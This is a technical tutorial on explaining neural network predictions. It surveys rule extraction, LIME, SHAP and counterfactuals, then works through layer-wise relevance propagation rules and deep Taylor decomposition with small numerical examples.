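# Explaining neural networks by propagating relevance back through their layers

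## What does it mean to explain a network from the inside?

Neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples. A programmer chooses the layout, and a training procedure adjusts many internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples. By the late 1990s, as Corbett-Clark noted in *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998), people were using these models to assess credit risk, diagnose disease and detect industrial faults, and critics often complained that nobody could see why a network gave a particular answer. An applicant refused credit might have a legal right to ask why.

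We can explain a model from the outside, by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs (an *input-output explanation*), or from the inside, by computing the explanation from its internal parts (a *decompositional explanation*). The best-known decompositional methods for single predictions belong to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods from 2015 that passes the output back through the network until every input has been assigned a share of it.

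### What a network computes

The plainest kind of network, the feedforward network, consists of units (or "neurons") in layers, with numbers flowing one way from input to output. Each unit multiplies every number arriving from the layer below by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant, the *bias*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the total. The result is the unit's *activation*. If a_i stands for the activation of unit i in the layer below, and w_ij for the weight on the connection from i to j, then

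a_j = g(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j)

A common choice for g is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Networks of the 1990s mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The last layer of a classifier usually outputs one raw score, called a *logit*, for each class, and another formula converts the logits into probabilities.

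Anyone who has a network's weights can reproduce its decision exactly, one multiplication at a time, but this doesn't make the decision intelligible, partly because there are so many weights. Connecting each pixel of a 28-by-28 image to 100 units takes 78,400 weights in the first layer alone, and Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, already described networks with millions of parameters as not unusual.

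But a small network can be opaque too, because the effect of each weight depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. If it receives 3 and 1, its total and its activation are both 4. If it receives 1 and 3, its total is −2, its activation is zero, and a small change to either weight has no effect on later layers. Meaning also tends to spread across units. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) describes "distributed" representations, in which a single number means almost nothing without its neighbours. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares a trained network to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery but did not say what it was.

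### Rules for the whole network

The first researchers to take up the problem wanted rules, such as "if x1 and not x2 and x5, then class 1", that would mimic a network on every possible input. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and counts 81 distinct methods in the 89 papers it reviews. By 1995 there were enough methods for *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) to propose a classification with five dimensions, including the form of the rules and the computation needed to find them. The dimension that later surveys mostly kept was "translucency", the extent to which a method uses the network's internal structure.

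*Decompositional* methods find a rule for each hidden and output unit, then merge these into rules that run from inputs to outputs. Suppose that unit A has connections of weight 2 from B, C and D and of weight −2 from E, that all four are either on (1) or off (0), and that A switches on when its total exceeds 3. A search through the combinations gives four rules. One says that A is on when B, C and D are all on, whatever the state of E, and the other three say that A is on when a particular two of them are on and E is off. Towell and Shavlik, working through a similar case, saw that a single rule could cover all the combinations: "If 3 of { B, C, D, not(E)} then A."

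The search grows quickly, since a unit with n on-off inputs has up to 2^n combinations to check, or more than a million for 20 inputs. Towell and Shavlik shortened it by grouping connections of similar weight, giving each group its average, and discarding groups that made no difference to the unit. They also assumed that every unit is either fully on or fully off, which replaces the smooth sigmoid with a step. They conceded that the extracted rules make errors in both directions compared with the network, generally because many small weights that the rules leave out add up. So a method that uses every weight can still describe the network inaccurately.

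*Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and extraction as the task of learning the function it computes. The standard example is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), an algorithm that grows a decision tree using the network as an oracle to label cases. Because the network can label any number of made-up cases, the algorithm need not run short of data. Duch's lecture notes, *Understanding the data*, report that TREPAN considers more than 1,000 cases before choosing a split.

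Andrews, Diederich and Tickle put hybrid methods, which use some knowledge of the weights or architecture to help a learning algorithm, in a separate class called *eclectic*. The boundaries between classes are unclear. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) passes ranges of values through the layers to check whether a proposed rule always agrees with the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify this method as eclectic, while Corbett-Clark created a separate "functional" category for it.

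The pedagogical approach has the advantage of working on any model, whereas a decompositional method fits only the kind of model it was built for. Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed are pedagogical. The decompositional approach is supposed to be more precise in return. In *Methodology for Knowledge Extraction from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, Bondarenko and Aleksejeva (2018) scored it 4 for accuracy and 1 for portability, and gave the pedagogical approach 3 for both, though these scores are judgments drawn from the literature, not measurements. *Bern2Edge* (2026), on compiling networks for small devices, still sorts earlier work into pedagogical and decompositional, and legal scholars borrowed the terms for the debate about a right to explanation.

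### From every input to this one

Describing a whole network with rules tends to take a lot of them. Thrun tested his method on a robot arm problem with five input variables, where the task was to predict whether the tip of the arm was above the table. Corbett-Clark reports that ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, and that covering 84.4% took 10,000. Setiono got much shorter lists, 16 rules for a genetics problem and 8 for a sonar problem, but first had to prune the networks from 1,220 weights to 16 and from 186 to 15. Pruning that heavily works only if the network was not using most of its weights to begin with.

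Newer methods do better. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that on one standard benchmark ECLAIRE, an established decompositional method, needed about 392 clauses to agree with the network 87.4% of the time, while their own method needed six clauses to agree 90.8% of the time. They also extracted rules from a six-layer transformer (the design behind current language models) that sorted tweets by emotion. Six layers is still small, though by their account most earlier methods had been limited to small, fully connected networks.

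A single prediction is easier to explain than a whole network. Someone refused a loan doesn't need a description that holds for every applicant, and an explanation that covers only one input, or inputs close to it, can match the model more closely. Of the 81 methods in El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review, 78 describe the whole network and only three describe individual decisions. Newer methods that score inputs by importance, known as attribution methods, mostly explain individual decisions. According to the same review, however, a list of important inputs usually doesn't explain how those inputs work together.

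### Two questions about a single prediction

Imagine a lender whose model is linear, meaning that its score is just a weighted sum:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) − 3 × missed payments − 4

The lender approves any score above zero. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has never missed a payment scores 8 − 0 − 4 = 4, so the lender approves the loan.

*Sensitivity* is how much the score would change if an input moved slightly. In a linear model the weights give this directly. Here the score rises by 2 for each further £10,000 of income and falls by 3 for each missed payment. *Decomposition* measures how much of the present score is due to each input. The obvious method here is to multiply each input by its weight, which gives 8 to income and nothing to missed payments, with the bias of −4 left over. Missed payments therefore rank first by sensitivity, but income contributes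 more to the present score. The sensitivity ranking also depends on the units. If income is measured in thousands of pounds, its weight shrinks from 2 to 0.2, while its contribution stays at 8.

Weight times input gives a clean payment record no credit because it compares each input with zero, and this applicant has zero missed payments. Comparing the applicant instead with an average one, who earns £30,000 and has missed one payment, changes the result.

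| What the figures measure | Income | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score per unit (sensitivity) | +2 | −3 | no meaning |
| Contribution, compared with zero | +8 | 0 | 8, the score without its bias |
| Contribution, compared with the average applicant | +2 | +3 | 5, the gap between this score (4) and the average applicant's (−1) |

Every decomposition involves some comparison of this kind, whether or not anyone spells it out.

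The same distinction holds outside linear models. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, consider a model that applies a separate nonlinear function to each input and adds the results. The "natural decomposition" credits each input with its own term of the sum. If the input has an "off" state in which its term is zero, the credit equals the drop in output from switching it off. They compare this with sensitivity analysis, which in their version scores each input by the square of the output's local rate of change with respect to that input. On a simple two-dimensional function, the sensitivity scores bore no relation to the function's value and jumped in places, while the decomposition varied smoothly with the value.

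Requiring the shares to sum to the output doesn't determine what each share should be. Montavon and colleagues give two absurd schemes that meet this requirement. One spreads the output evenly over all the pixels of an image, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel.

### Explanations that need only queries

Both questions are open to someone who cannot see inside the model. The main input-output methods differ in what they ask of it.

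*Occlusion* replaces part of the input with something neutral, such as a grey patch over a region of an image, and records how far the output falls. It takes one query for the original input and one for each part. The result also depends on what is chosen as neutral. For the loan applicant, setting income to zero lowers the output by 8 points, while setting it to the average lowers it by 2.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the model around one input. It generates many variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model with few terms to the outputs. Inputs with large coefficients count as important. On the lender's formula, with raw numbers as inputs, LIME would give coefficients close to 2 and −3, so it is nearer to sensitivity. With text, it makes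 the variations by deleting words, so the coefficients estimate the effect of a word's presence. The variations are sampled randomly, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in the result. The user also has to choose whether to fit logits or probabilities. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), logits suit a linear model better because both can take any value, but probabilities are closer to the model's final decision.

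*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used method that gives each input one importance value for a particular prediction. Let val(T) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set T keep their present values and the rest vary as they do in the data. If T starts empty and the inputs join it one at a time, val can change with each addition. The Shapley value of input j is the change in val when j joins, averaged over all possible orders. The values always sum to the difference between this output and the average output, which makes them a decomposition. For a linear model, each input's Shapley value is weight × (input − average input) (*Beyond Demographic Parity*, 2023), as shown in the last row of the table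 above.

The formula holds if the missing inputs vary independently of the known ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes this "interventional" version from an "observational" one, in which the missing inputs take values that typically occur with the known ones. Under the observational version, an input with a weight of zero can receive credit just because it correlates with an input the model uses.

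Either way, the user needs background data, access to the model and a great many queries, since thirty inputs have over a billion subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP does this with a regression much like LIME's.

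*Counterfactual explanations* describe a change to the input, preferably a small one, that would have produced a different decision, instead of giving scores. The applicant above would have been refused with an income of £20,000 or with two missed payments. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Finding one requires a search that queries the model at each step, but the search can work from the decisions alone, so the model's owner need not reveal a score.

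A method can measure sensitivity or decompose the output whether or not it uses the network's internals. Shapley values decompose an output using only the network's inputs and outputs, and someone with full access to the weights may use them only to compute a sensitivity.

### Where weight times input stops working

It can be hard to decide how much each input contributes to even a single unit's activation. Suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1, so that its activation is max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). When both inputs are 1, the activation is 1. Multiplying each weight by its input credits each input with 1, for a total of 2, and the bias accounts for the difference. Occlusion also credits each input with 1, because setting either to zero switches the unit off. Shapley values, with zero standing in for a missing input, credit each with a half. When the unit is off,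 its sensitivity to small changes in either input is zero, however close it is to switching on.

A deep network contains many such units, and most of them take the activations of other units as inputs. Montavon and colleagues take advantage of this structure. Each unit computes a simple function that is far easier to decompose than the whole network, and the pieces can then be passed back one layer at a time. The method also needs a formula, called the *propagation rule*, for splitting each unit's share among the units that feed it and for handling the bias.

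## How is relevance passed from one layer to the one below?

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing each unit's relevance among the units below it, in proportion to what each added to its total. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier version for hierarchical networks. They compare passing relevance down to an electrical circuit, in which all the current that flows into a junction has to flow out.

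### The algorithm

The procedure passes *relevance* backwards through the network. The relevance of unit i, R_i, is the share of the explained output attributed to that unit. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on the input and store every activation.
2. Pick one output to explain, usually the logit of one class. Its relevance is its own value, and the other outputs start with a relevance of zero.
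3. For each unit j in the upper layer, work out what each lower unit i contributed to its total. The contribution is a_i w_ij, and the total is z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j. Send unit i the fraction a_i w_ij / z_j of unit j's relevance.
4. Add up everything that arrives at each lower unit. The sum is that unit's relevance.
5. Move down one layer and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the inputs have their scores.

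Steps 3 and 4 together make the basic propagation rule, which later papers call LRP-0:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

The nonlinear function g doesn't appear in the formula and affects the result only through the activations stored in step 1. The rule therefore needs no derivatives, and Bach and colleagues point out that it works even when g is discontinuous.

Layers that don't compute weighted sums need their own rules for passing relevance down. A max-pooling layer, for example, passes on only the largest activation in a group. The original method gave all the relevance to the unit with that activation. Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide it among the units in proportion to their activations, so that a tiny change in the input can't move all the relevance from one unit to another.

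### A network with two inputs

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, 2·x1 − 0.5·x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

If x1 is 1 and x2 is 2, then h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and y is 5. The output of 5 is the sum of 6 from h1 and −1 from h2, so LRP-0 gives these hidden units relevances of 6 and −1.

One layer down, x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 2 to h1's total of 3, so x1 gets a third of h1's relevance of 6 and x2 gets two thirds. For h2, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1, for a total of 1. The relevance of h2 is −1, so x1 gets 2 × (−1) = −2 and x2 gets (−1) × (−1) = +1. The score for x2 is positive because x2 reduces the value of a unit that lowers the output.

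| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| x2 | +4 | +1 | 5 |

So x1 gets a score of zero, as if it had no connection to the output, although it has two substantial effects that cancel. It would be blank on a *heatmap*, a picture that colours each input by its relevance. The intermediate results still contain the cancelled amounts, so someone who suspects a cancellation can look at the relevance passing through one hidden unit at a time, which Montavon and colleagues call filtering.

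Setting x1 to zero lowers y from 5 to 4, and setting x2 to zero lowers it from 5 to 0, so the occlusion scores are 1 and 5. LRP-0 instead gives x1 a score of zero. The scores for x1 differ because h2 switches off when x1 falls to 0.5. As x1 falls from 1 to 0.5, its effects through h1 and h2 cancel, and y stays at 5. Below 0.5, only the effect through h1 remains, and y drops by 1 as x1 falls to zero. LRP-0 uses the network as it is for this input, with h2 on, and doesn't account for what happens once h2 is off.

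If missing inputs are set to zero, the Shapley values are 0.5 for x1 and 4.5 for the other input. Adding x1 first leaves y at 0, while adding it second raises y from 4 to 5, so the average change is 0.5. The Shapley values and the LRP-0 scores both add up to 5, but LRP-0 gives x1 a score of 0.

### What conservation leaves open

In the example, relevance sums to 5 at the output, at the hidden layer (6 − 1) and at the inputs (0 + 5). Keeping the same total at every layer is called *conservation*. It holds for LRP-0 in a network without biases because the fractions of relevance that each unit passes down sum to one.

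Bach and colleagues made conservation part of the definition of LRP, though they knew that it doesn't determine the shares. As a counterexample, they give a rule that splits the output of a linear model in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Applied to the output unit above, this rule would give h1 six sevenths of 5, about 4.29, and h2 the remaining 0.71. The sum is right, but h2 gets a positive score although it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues suggest a further constraint for units whose relevance and total are both positive. Among the lower units with positive contributions, one with a larger contribution should never get a smaller share. This restricts the order of the shares but doesn't determine their exact size.

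Biases break conservation. In the earlier ReLU unit, with weights and inputs of 1 and a bias of −1, LRP-0 sends each input the unit's whole relevance, so twice as much leaves the unit as entered it. In general, the inputs of unit j together receive

R_j (1 − b_j / z_j)

When the total is positive, a positive bias absorbs relevance and a negative bias adds some. One can accept this difference or, as Bach and colleagues allow, spread it over the inputs. One can also leave the bias out of the denominator so that the fractions sum to one. In the example, each input would then get half of the relevance.

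Software differs in how it handles biases. Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, includes the bias in the denominator of LRP-0, whereas the sample code in the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, written for a different rule, sets biases to zero before dividing. Anyone comparing scores from two packages needs to check which convention each one follows. The tutorial also advises forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, but that only helps people who train their own network.

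### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The gradient of the output consists of its rates of change with respect to each input. In the example, with both hidden units on, y simplifies to 2(x1 + x2) − (2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 2.5·x2, so the rates of change with respect to x1 and x2 are 0 and 2.5. Multiplying them by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 0 and 5, the same scores as LRP-0.

For any ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives the same scores as *gradient × input*, which multiplies each input by the output's rate of change with respect to that input. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give a short proof that works down the network one layer at a time, and they trace the result to earlier work by Shrikumar and colleagues.

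Let c_j be the rate of change of y with respect to a_j, and suppose that R_j = a_j c_j for every unit j in some layer. This is true at the output, where the relevance is y and the rate of change of y with respect to itself is 1. Let i be a unit in the layer below.

- If unit j is on, its activation equals its total, so a_j = z_j. The relevance it sends to unit i is (a_i w_ij / z_j) × a_j c_j, which simplifies to a_i w_ij c_j.
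- If unit j is off, then a_j = 0, so its relevance is zero and it sends nothing.

Adding these up gives R_i = a_i × Σ w_ij c_j, where the sum covers only the units that are on. By the chain rule, that sum is also the rate of change of y with respect to a_i, because a ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. So R_i = a_i c_i, and the same argument applies to the next layer down. At the input layer, the relevance is x_i times the gradient.

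The proof requires only that an active unit's activation equal its total. The equality therefore still holds if the network has biases and the denominator includes them, but the scores then no longer sum to y.

On such a network, the basic LRP rule provides nothing beyond a standard gradient computation and one multiplication, and it shares the gradient's defects. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In the example, with x2 fixed at 2, the LRP-0 scores are almost exactly (1, 4) when x1 is just below 0.5 and (0, 5) when it is just above, although y is 5 on both sides.

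Deep networks have many such switches, and Samek and colleagues note that the number of jumps can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with depth. When they fed VGG-16, a standard image network, successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output did. Researchers call this problem *gradient shattering*, and it is a large part of why LRP has more than one rule.

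### Rules that reduce cancellation

When a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, LRP-0 can give its inputs relevances much larger in size than the unit's own. For example, if the contributions are 10 and −9.9, they sum to 0.1, so LRP-0 gives one input 100 times the unit's relevance and the other −99 times. The other common rules all limit this by changing the fraction of relevance each input receives.

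**LRP-ε** adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) × R_j

Units with a small total lose proportionally more of their relevance, so weak and contradictory signals fade out. The lost relevance isn't passed to the layer below, so conservation fails even without biases. With ε = 1, the inputs in the example score about 0.42 and 2.92, which sum to about 3.33 instead of 5. With a very large ε, nearly all the relevance would be lost.

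**LRP-γ** increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones alone. If w⁺ stands for a weight when it is positive and zero otherwise, then

R_i = Σ_j a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / (Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺)) × R_j

where k runs over all the units that feed j. Samek and colleagues also include the bias in the denominator. With γ = 1 in the example, the contributions to the output become 12 and −1, so the hidden units get 12/11 and −1/11 of 5, or about 5.45 and −0.45. Below h2, the contributions become 4 and −1, and the fractions shrink from 2 and −1 to 4/3 and −1/3. The inputs end up with about 1.21 and 3.79. Negative evidence still counts, only for less.

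**The z⁺ rule** drops the negative contributions altogether:

R_i = Σ_j a_i w_ij⁺ / (Σ_k a_k w_kj⁺) × R_j

In the example, h1 takes all 5 units of relevance and h2 takes none, and the inputs score 1.67 and 3.33. LRP-γ approaches this result as γ grows. If the output is positive, no score can be negative, so a z⁺ heatmap never shows evidence against a class. The z⁺ rule can be derived from deep Taylor decomposition, and another group's method, *excitation backprop*, uses the same formula. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), using the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer is a common default for images, partly because it has no parameter to set.

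**LRP-αβ** handles the positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user decide how much each should count:

R_i = Σ_j (α × a_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k a_k w_kj⁺ − β × a_i w_ij⁻ / Σ_k a_k w_kj⁻) × R_j

Here w⁻ is the negative part of a weight, and α − β must equal 1 for relevance to be conserved. (Bach and colleagues wrote the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1.) Choosing α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. The other common choice is α = 2 and β = 1.

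The formula is undefined for a unit like h1, which has no negative contributions, because the second fraction becomes zero divided by zero. If that fraction is set to zero, α = 2 doubles the relevance that h1 sends down. If h1 instead uses the z⁺ rule, the example's inputs score −6.67 and 11.67. These do sum to 5, but x1 has gone from irrelevant to strongly negative. Every layer with β above zero can enlarge the positive and negative amounts in this way. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 worked well on one image network but α = 1 was more stable on a deeper one, and this enlargement may be part of the reason.

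The table collects the scores for the same input to the same network.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, or gradient × input | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| z⁺ rule | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 (z⁺ for h1) | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |
| Setting one input to zero | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shapley values, compared with zero | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

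Four of the LRP variants conserve relevance exactly, yet the relevance they assign to x1 ranges from −6.67 to 1.67, so we can't use conservation to decide which of them to believe. All of the methods rank x2 as more important than x1, but this network is tiny, and their rankings might differ in a larger one.

The gentler rules do keep the scores continuous. The z⁺ scores are close to (1, 4) both just before and just after x1 passes 0.5, where h2 switches on. LRP-γ and LRP-ε also avoid the jump, because h2's relevance shrinks to zero at the switching point but their denominators for h2 don't.

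### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule for the whole network. By 2019 many researchers had moved to *composite rules*, which use different formulas at different depths. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers had adopted composite rules because the heatmaps looked better, and set out to measure whether the heatmaps were actually better.

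The usual method for an image network applies different rules to different layers. It uses LRP-ε or LRP-0 for the last few layers, which are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. It uses LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers underneath, whose units each depend on a small patch of the image. For the layer next to the pixels, it often uses the *flat* rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs.

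Each choice makes up for a weakness of another. Using LRP-0 throughout a deep network produces noisy heatmaps because of gradient shattering. LRP-αβ produces clean heatmaps when used throughout, but they barely depend on the class. For a picture of a cat and a dog, it highlights much the same areas for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog". The information that separates the two classes lies largely in the negative weights near the output, where the composite recipe keeps their full effect.

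The two-input network shows the effect. With LRP-0 at the output, the hidden units have relevances of 6 and −1, as before. With the z⁺ rule below, h1 passes 2 to x1 and 4 to x2, and h2 passes its whole −1 to x1, so the scores are (1, 4). The negative evidence from h2 cancels only part of the relevance x1 receives from h1. Using the z⁺ rule in both layers would have removed that negative evidence.

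The flat rule at the bottom deals with a separate problem, inputs of zero. Every rule that multiplies by the input gives them a score of zero, just as weight times input gave the loan applicant no credit for a clean payment record. If black is coded as zero in an image, no black pixel can be relevant. Bach and colleagues ran into a version of this with handwritten digits, where the absence of a horizontal stroke helps distinguish a "1" from a "7". In their first experiment, blank pixels had non-zero values only because they had subtracted the mean from the data. The flat rule ignores pixel values, so recoding black as another number doesn't affect how it divides relevance. However, it can't distinguish between pixels within a patch, and using it for several layers produces a coarser map that marks the region of the cat but not the pattern of its fur.

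Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the recipe on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box for the correct class. This test is fair only if the networks rely on the objects, so the researchers checked this by covering either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the correct class's logit more. The table gives the average share of positive relevance inside the box for objects that take up at most a quarter of the image.

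| Rule | PASCAL VOC photographs, CaffeNet | ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 30.7% | 39.7% |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| LRP-αβ with α = 1 in every layer | 16.3% | 30.6% |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 10.0% | 12.8% |

The composite rule performed best on both image sets. Of the two uniform rules, LRP-0 did better on CaffeNet and worse on VGG-16, which is deeper. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its weaker performance on VGG-16 to gradient shattering, but the two networks were also tested on different photographs. VOC pictures often contain several kinds of object, which lowers the score of a rule that highlights all of them. The composite rule's advantage also depends on the objects being small. Over all ImageNet objects, it placed 71.4% of positive relevance inside the box, compared with 71.0% for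 guided backprop, an older method that modifies the gradient.

This is decent evidence that composite heatmaps point to the right object more often, but weaker evidence that they identify the right features of that object. The composite rule has nevertheless become common. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used LRP-ε with ε = 1 for the classification layer and LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes the composite rule as suggested best practice for geoscientists.

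Users have a lot of freedom in choosing a rule for each layer. Samek and colleagues describe a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. With LRP-ε in every layer, the heatmaps were too intricate to read. With a composite rule they became clear, and showed that baldness counted as evidence both for ages 0 to 2 and for 60 and over. They advise trying different parameters, which is sensible, but someone who keeps adjusting the rules until the heatmap makes sense may end up with one that reflects their own expectations. Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing by a numerical test, such as how quickly the output falls as the most relevant pixels are removed. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the choice with an evolutionary search that optimises heatmaps for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness. A heatmap tuned to do well on one test needs to be checked with a different one.

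### The modified backward pass

Training a network already requires software that computes gradients by working backwards through the layers. LRP can reuse it. Samek and colleagues write LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ as one formula and compute it in four steps for each layer:

1. Run the layer forwards with adjusted weights (w + γw⁺) and add ε, which gives a denominator for each upper unit.
2. Divide each upper unit's relevance by its denominator.
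3. Send the results backwards through the adjusted weights, as in an ordinary gradient computation.
4. Multiply by the activations of the lower layer.

For the bottom layer of the example under LRP-0, the denominators are 3 and 1. Dividing the relevances 6 and −1 by them gives 2 and −1. Sending these back through the weights gives 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 0 for x1 and 1×2 + (−0.5)×(−1) = 2.5 for x2. Multiplying by the inputs then gives relevances of 0 and 5. The intermediate numbers, 0 and 2.5, are the gradient, consistent with the proof. Under another rule, they would be a modified gradient.

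Looping over layers is awkward for networks such as ResNet-50, where some connections skip layers. For these, Samek and colleagues rewrite each layer so that its output is unchanged but the software's automatic gradient follows the LRP rule instead. The programmer then asks for the gradient of the whole network once and multiplies it by the input. (A first layer with a special rule for pixels needs a few extra terms.)

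Either way, an explanation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. Samek and colleagues compared the speed of relevance propagation with that of occlusion and *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. They measured speed in explanations per second on a graphics processor.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
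|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |

LRP was about 85 times as fast as occlusion on VGG-16 and took only about three times as long as the prediction itself. The exact ratios depend on the settings. Occlusion moved a 32-by-32 patch across the image in steps of 16 pixels, and larger steps would have been faster but given coarser results. Integrated gradients used 25 evaluations per image, partly to smooth out noise. Gradient × input, like LRP, takes a single backward pass, so speed is a reason to choose LRP over methods that need many evaluations, but not over gradient × input.

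The saving matters most when someone wants to explain every prediction in a large dataset. However, LRP needs access to the network's weights and activations, and a programmer has to supply a suitable rule for each type of layer.

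## Does deep Taylor decomposition justify the rules?

In the two-input network, four LRP variants that all conserved relevance gave x1 scores between −6.67 and 1.67. A theory that derived the rules from something more basic might show which variant to use. Montavon and colleagues proposed one, deep Taylor decomposition, in 2017. They wrote that Bach and colleagues' rules had done well in tests, but that the choice among them was mainly heuristic. Deep Taylor decomposition derives a rule by approximating each neuron with a linear function around a chosen reference input.

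The theory gave LRP considerable credibility. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) quote a 2022 overview that lists LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among its main advantages, but they argue that the theory doesn't provide adequate support for the method.

### What the theory asks of a heatmap

Deep Taylor decomposition explains an output f(x) that is never negative, where zero means that the network finds no trace of the object in the image. Montavon and colleagues define three properties of a heatmap:

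- It is *conservative* if the pixel scores always sum to f(x).
- It is *positive* if no score is ever below zero.
- It is *consistent* if it is both conservative and positive.

When the output is zero, a consistent heatmap must be blank, whereas one that is only conservative could contain large positive and negative scores that cancel. But positivity also prevents a heatmap from showing evidence against the object, such as the evidence from h2 in the two-input network.

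Montavon and colleagues point out that the two absurd schemes described earlier are both consistent. They think no one can in practice list every property a good heatmap should have. They therefore derive the heatmap from a mathematical model and use the definitions only as a check, so the result depends heavily on the model.

### Expanding the whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at some reference point plus its slope there times the distance moved. With several inputs, each has its own slope:

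f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + ε

Here x̃ is the reference point and ε is the error of the linear approximation. If x̃ is a *root point*, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the first term disappears and the output is a sum with one term per pixel, plus ε. Each pixel's term becomes its relevance score.

The 2015 preprint by Montavon and colleagues illustrates this with a photograph of a building. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. Subtracting it from the original leaves only the building, and multiplying the difference by the gradient shows which parts of the building matter to the classifier. On this account, a good root point removes whatever made the output positive and changes as little else as possible, which suggests using the root nearest to the input. For a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root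 points in the same direction as the difference x − x̃, so no score is negative.

Conservation isn't guaranteed, because the first-order Taylor expansion leaves out the higher-order terms, ε. For example, the only root of f(x) = x² is 0, where the slope is also 0, so at x = 3 the first-order expansion accounts for none of the output of 9. With several inputs, most of the missing terms involve more than one pixel, and there is no obvious way to divide them among the pixels.

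Finding the nearest root is also difficult. It takes an iterative search that may get stuck. In a large image network the result is often useless, because tiny, carefully chosen changes can switch off the network's output. The nearest root then looks identical to the original image, and the difference between them doesn't show where the building is.

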